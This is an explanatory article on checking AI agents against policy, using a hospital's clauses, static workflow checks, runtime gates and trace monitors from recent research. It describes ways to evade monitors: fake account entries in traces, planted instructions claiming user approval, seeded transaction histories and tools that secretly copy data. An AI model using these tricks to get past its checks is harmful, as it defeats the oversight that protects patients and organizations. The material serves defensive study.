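Some developers fix the agent's possible steps in advance as a graph, where each node is a step and each arrow a permitted move to the next. A program can check this graph without running the agent. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the graph from four common agent frameworks. In one example, the developer of an agent that sorts, drafts and sends emails adds a drafting step for ordinary mail but forgets to connect it to the sending step. A test with only urgent emails would miss this dead end, but the tool finds it and displays the route to it.

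To check whether a person must approve every payment, the tool removes all approval steps from the graph and looks for a route from the start to "pay". If it finds a route, the agent could pay without approval. For rules about order, the tool pairs each step with the state of the rule, such as "approved" or "not yet approved", and searches all reachable pairs. This takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 steps.

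Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows. It found structural faults in 27% of them and a missing human approval in 55%. The researchers built these workflows themselves to test the tool, so the figures don't indicate how common such faults are in real systems.

This kind of check is of little use when the agent plans its steps during the run. The graph of such an agent may be a single loop, in which the model picks any tool, reads the result and picks again. That loop allows the tools to run in any order, including payment before approval, so the check can only show that a violation is possible. In some frameworks, the agent can also add steps or other agents while it works. The earlier result then no longer applies, and the checker has to check the new graph at run time.

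*VeriGuard* (2025) applies proof to the code that checks an agent's actions instead of to the agent's plan. A language model writes a policy function and a formal statement of what the function must do, and a verifier proves that the function meets the statement. During the run, the function checks each action before it takes effect. The proof holds whatever plan the agent makes, but it does not show that the formal statement matches the written policy. According to Yu and colleagues, VeriGuard also uses a language model during the run to translate the agent's data into the function's inputs. If that model passes on a payment of 1,000 as 100, the function can approve a payment that exceeds the spending limit, even though the function was proved correct.

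### What monitors found in recorded traces

Formal monitors that could track clause E, the 30-day deadline, work on traces, so researchers can test them on recorded runs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed such recordings through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action: destroying data, switching off protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings.

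The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. But they also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo runs with no attack. At that rate, a hospital that handled 1,000 ordinary requests a month would get about 290 false alarms.

This was largely because the recordings lacked the history that the rules needed. In the 6,899 AgentDojo runs that the researchers examined, the user gives one instruction at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything, so the monitor flagged every risky type of action. None of the collections recorded the state of the system before and after an action. They also lacked real timestamps, so the researchers could test rules about elapsed time only on logs they wrote themselves.

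Approvals do appear when the test gives users a chance to approve. In τ-bench, the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't show how many the monitor would catch.

More specific rules did better where the recordings contained the facts needed to apply them. When the monitor flagged only payments to accounts that had not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient, false alarms in banking fell from 44% to 24% of ordinary runs. Detection of successful attacks fell less, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

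An attacker could easily defeat this rule by adding a one-line fake account entry to the recording. The monitor then accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged, and the same trick worked in 99% of the flagged office runs. The researchers then changed the rule to trust an account or address only if it came back in response to a lookup the agent had made. After this change, the fake entry failed in every run, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat the revised rule.

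Without an attacker, the weak and strong versions of the rule gave identical results, so a test on ordinary traffic would not have revealed the difference.

### Assigning each clause to a check

An organization can use these results to decide where to check each of its clauses. It should first split a clause into separate conditions, because one condition may need only a date while another needs a doctor's opinion. It can then ask five questions about each condition:

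1. Can a program settle it for every possible run from the permissions, the rules or a fixed workflow? If so, check it before the agent starts and again whenever any of these change.
2. Does the answer depend only on the proposed action? If so, a gate without memory is enough.
3. Does the answer depend on earlier events? If so, the gate needs a reliable record of them.
4. Does compliance require an event that the gate cannot cause? If so, use a monitor that warns a named person well before the deadline.
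5. Does the answer need judgment? If so, have a person decide before the action if a mistake would do serious, irreversible harm. Otherwise, an audit may be enough.

Kekatos and colleagues similarly divide policies on traces by whether they concern a single action, earlier data, elapsed time or the meaning of free text.

More than one answer can be "yes". Clause E depends on an earlier event, the arrival of the request, but storing its date isn't enough, because the gate can't write the reply. The hospital should give each condition to the earliest check that has the facts needed to decide it. An early check can prevent harm and may cover cases that nobody has tested. But a check without those facts has to block harmless actions or let violations through, as the rule about named recipients did on Slack.

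For the hospital's seven clauses, the procedure gives:

| Clause | Where to check it | Facts the check needs | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No permission to open psychotherapy notes | Static check at every change of permissions or rules | Permissions, access rules and what each tool can read | Label the notes correctly |
| B. The requester may not approve the payment | Static check if the roles can stay separate, otherwise a gate | The role table, or the person for whom the agent made the request | Decide whether anyone needs both roles |
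| C. Daily cap on payments to one recipient | Gate with a running total | All payments to that recipient today, including those by staff | Set the cap |
| D. Nothing sent after consent is withdrawn | Gate with memory | The consent register | Open letters and record withdrawals promptly |
| E. Answer within 30 days | Monitor with reminders | Date of receipt, any extension and the date of the answer | Prepare and check the answer |
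| F. Records to the police after a suspicious death | A doctor's decision, then a gate | The doctor's signed record, made before the disclosure | Form the suspicion and decide whether to disclose |
| G. Minimum necessary disclosure | Gate for routine requests on a list, a reviewer for the rest | Recipient, purpose and requested fields | Write the list, decide unusual cases and audit a sample |

The earliest possible check is not always the best one for clause B, because a small department may have only one manager who can do both jobs.

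Some violations don't occur at a tool call that changes data, so a gate on those calls comes too late. *PolicyGuide* reports that 54.0% of the requirements in the telephone company's policy concern the order of steps, compared with 4.7% for the airline and 3.6% for the retailer. The paper proves that even an ideal verifier keeps a procedure valid only if it runs at every point where the agent could first depart from the procedure. The hospital's gate therefore has to cover chat replies to patients, because an agent can disclose a diagnosis there without using the email tool.

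### What the gate has to control and whom it can believe

Palumbo and colleagues state two conditions for FORGE's guarantee, and both apply to every other gate. Every action the policy covers must pass through the gate before taking effect, and the facts the gate uses must be correct.

To meet the first condition, the hospital has to know everything its agent can do. FORGE does not control actions that bypass the software layers it monitors, such as the agent's code writing data directly to a network connection. Tools can also do things their descriptions don't mention. *ToolGuardian* therefore examines a tool's observed behavior before admitting it, and then checks each use separately. If the records tool also saves a copy of every document to an outside server, the hospital should discover this before the agent opens a file.

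The gate should take its facts from the organization's own records, never from the agent. NOMOS accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's messages. If a planted instruction leads the agent to claim that "the user has approved this transfer", the gate's record doesn't change.

Trusted records can still contain an attacker's data. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a small payment into an account to appear in its transaction history. A rule that trusts past counterparties would then allow money to be sent to the attacker. The hospital could avoid this by accepting only suppliers whom staff have approved.

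The wording of a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. If the consent register is unavailable, "Refuse if the patient has withdrawn consent" allows a letter to be sent, because the gate finds no withdrawal, while "Send only if the register confirms valid consent" stops it. Yu and colleagues prefer the second form for approvals. Reddy and colleagues chose the opposite default for technical failures, so their software allows an action if the gate crashes. That avoids needless refusals in an experiment, but a hospital should not accept it for disclosures it cannot take back.

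An approval should also cover one specific action. In NOMOS, an attempted change uses up the customer's "yes", even if the attempt fails for a technical reason. Having to confirm the same booking again can annoy the customer, but this rule prevents the agent from using an old approval for a change the customer never agreed to.

The hospital can first run a gate for a few weeks in a mode that records what it would have refused but blocks nothing. Staff should examine those refusals separately for each rule, as Reddy and colleagues did, because an average over all rules could have hidden the faulty baggage gate. They should also check a sample of the actions the gate would have allowed against the full written policy, to find clauses that nobody encoded. The hospital should then run a supervised trial with blocking switched on, because refusals change what the agent does next.

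### When the law requires records and oversight

The law requires logging or human oversight for some systems. HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and to allow effective human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Whether an office agent counts as high-risk depends on its use.

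An organization can sort these duties with the same five questions. Before the agent starts, a program can check that logging is on, and a monitor can raise an alarm if entries stop arriving. A person has to judge whether whoever is in charge of oversight understands the system well enough to step in.

The log also has to contain what later checks will need. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event, including the time, the person or agent responsible, the recipient, the source of the data, an identifier for any approval, and the state before and after the action. The software around the agent has this information when the agent calls a tool, so recording it takes little extra work. If the software records only the tool's name and inputs, an auditor may be unable to tell months later whether anyone approved a disclosure.
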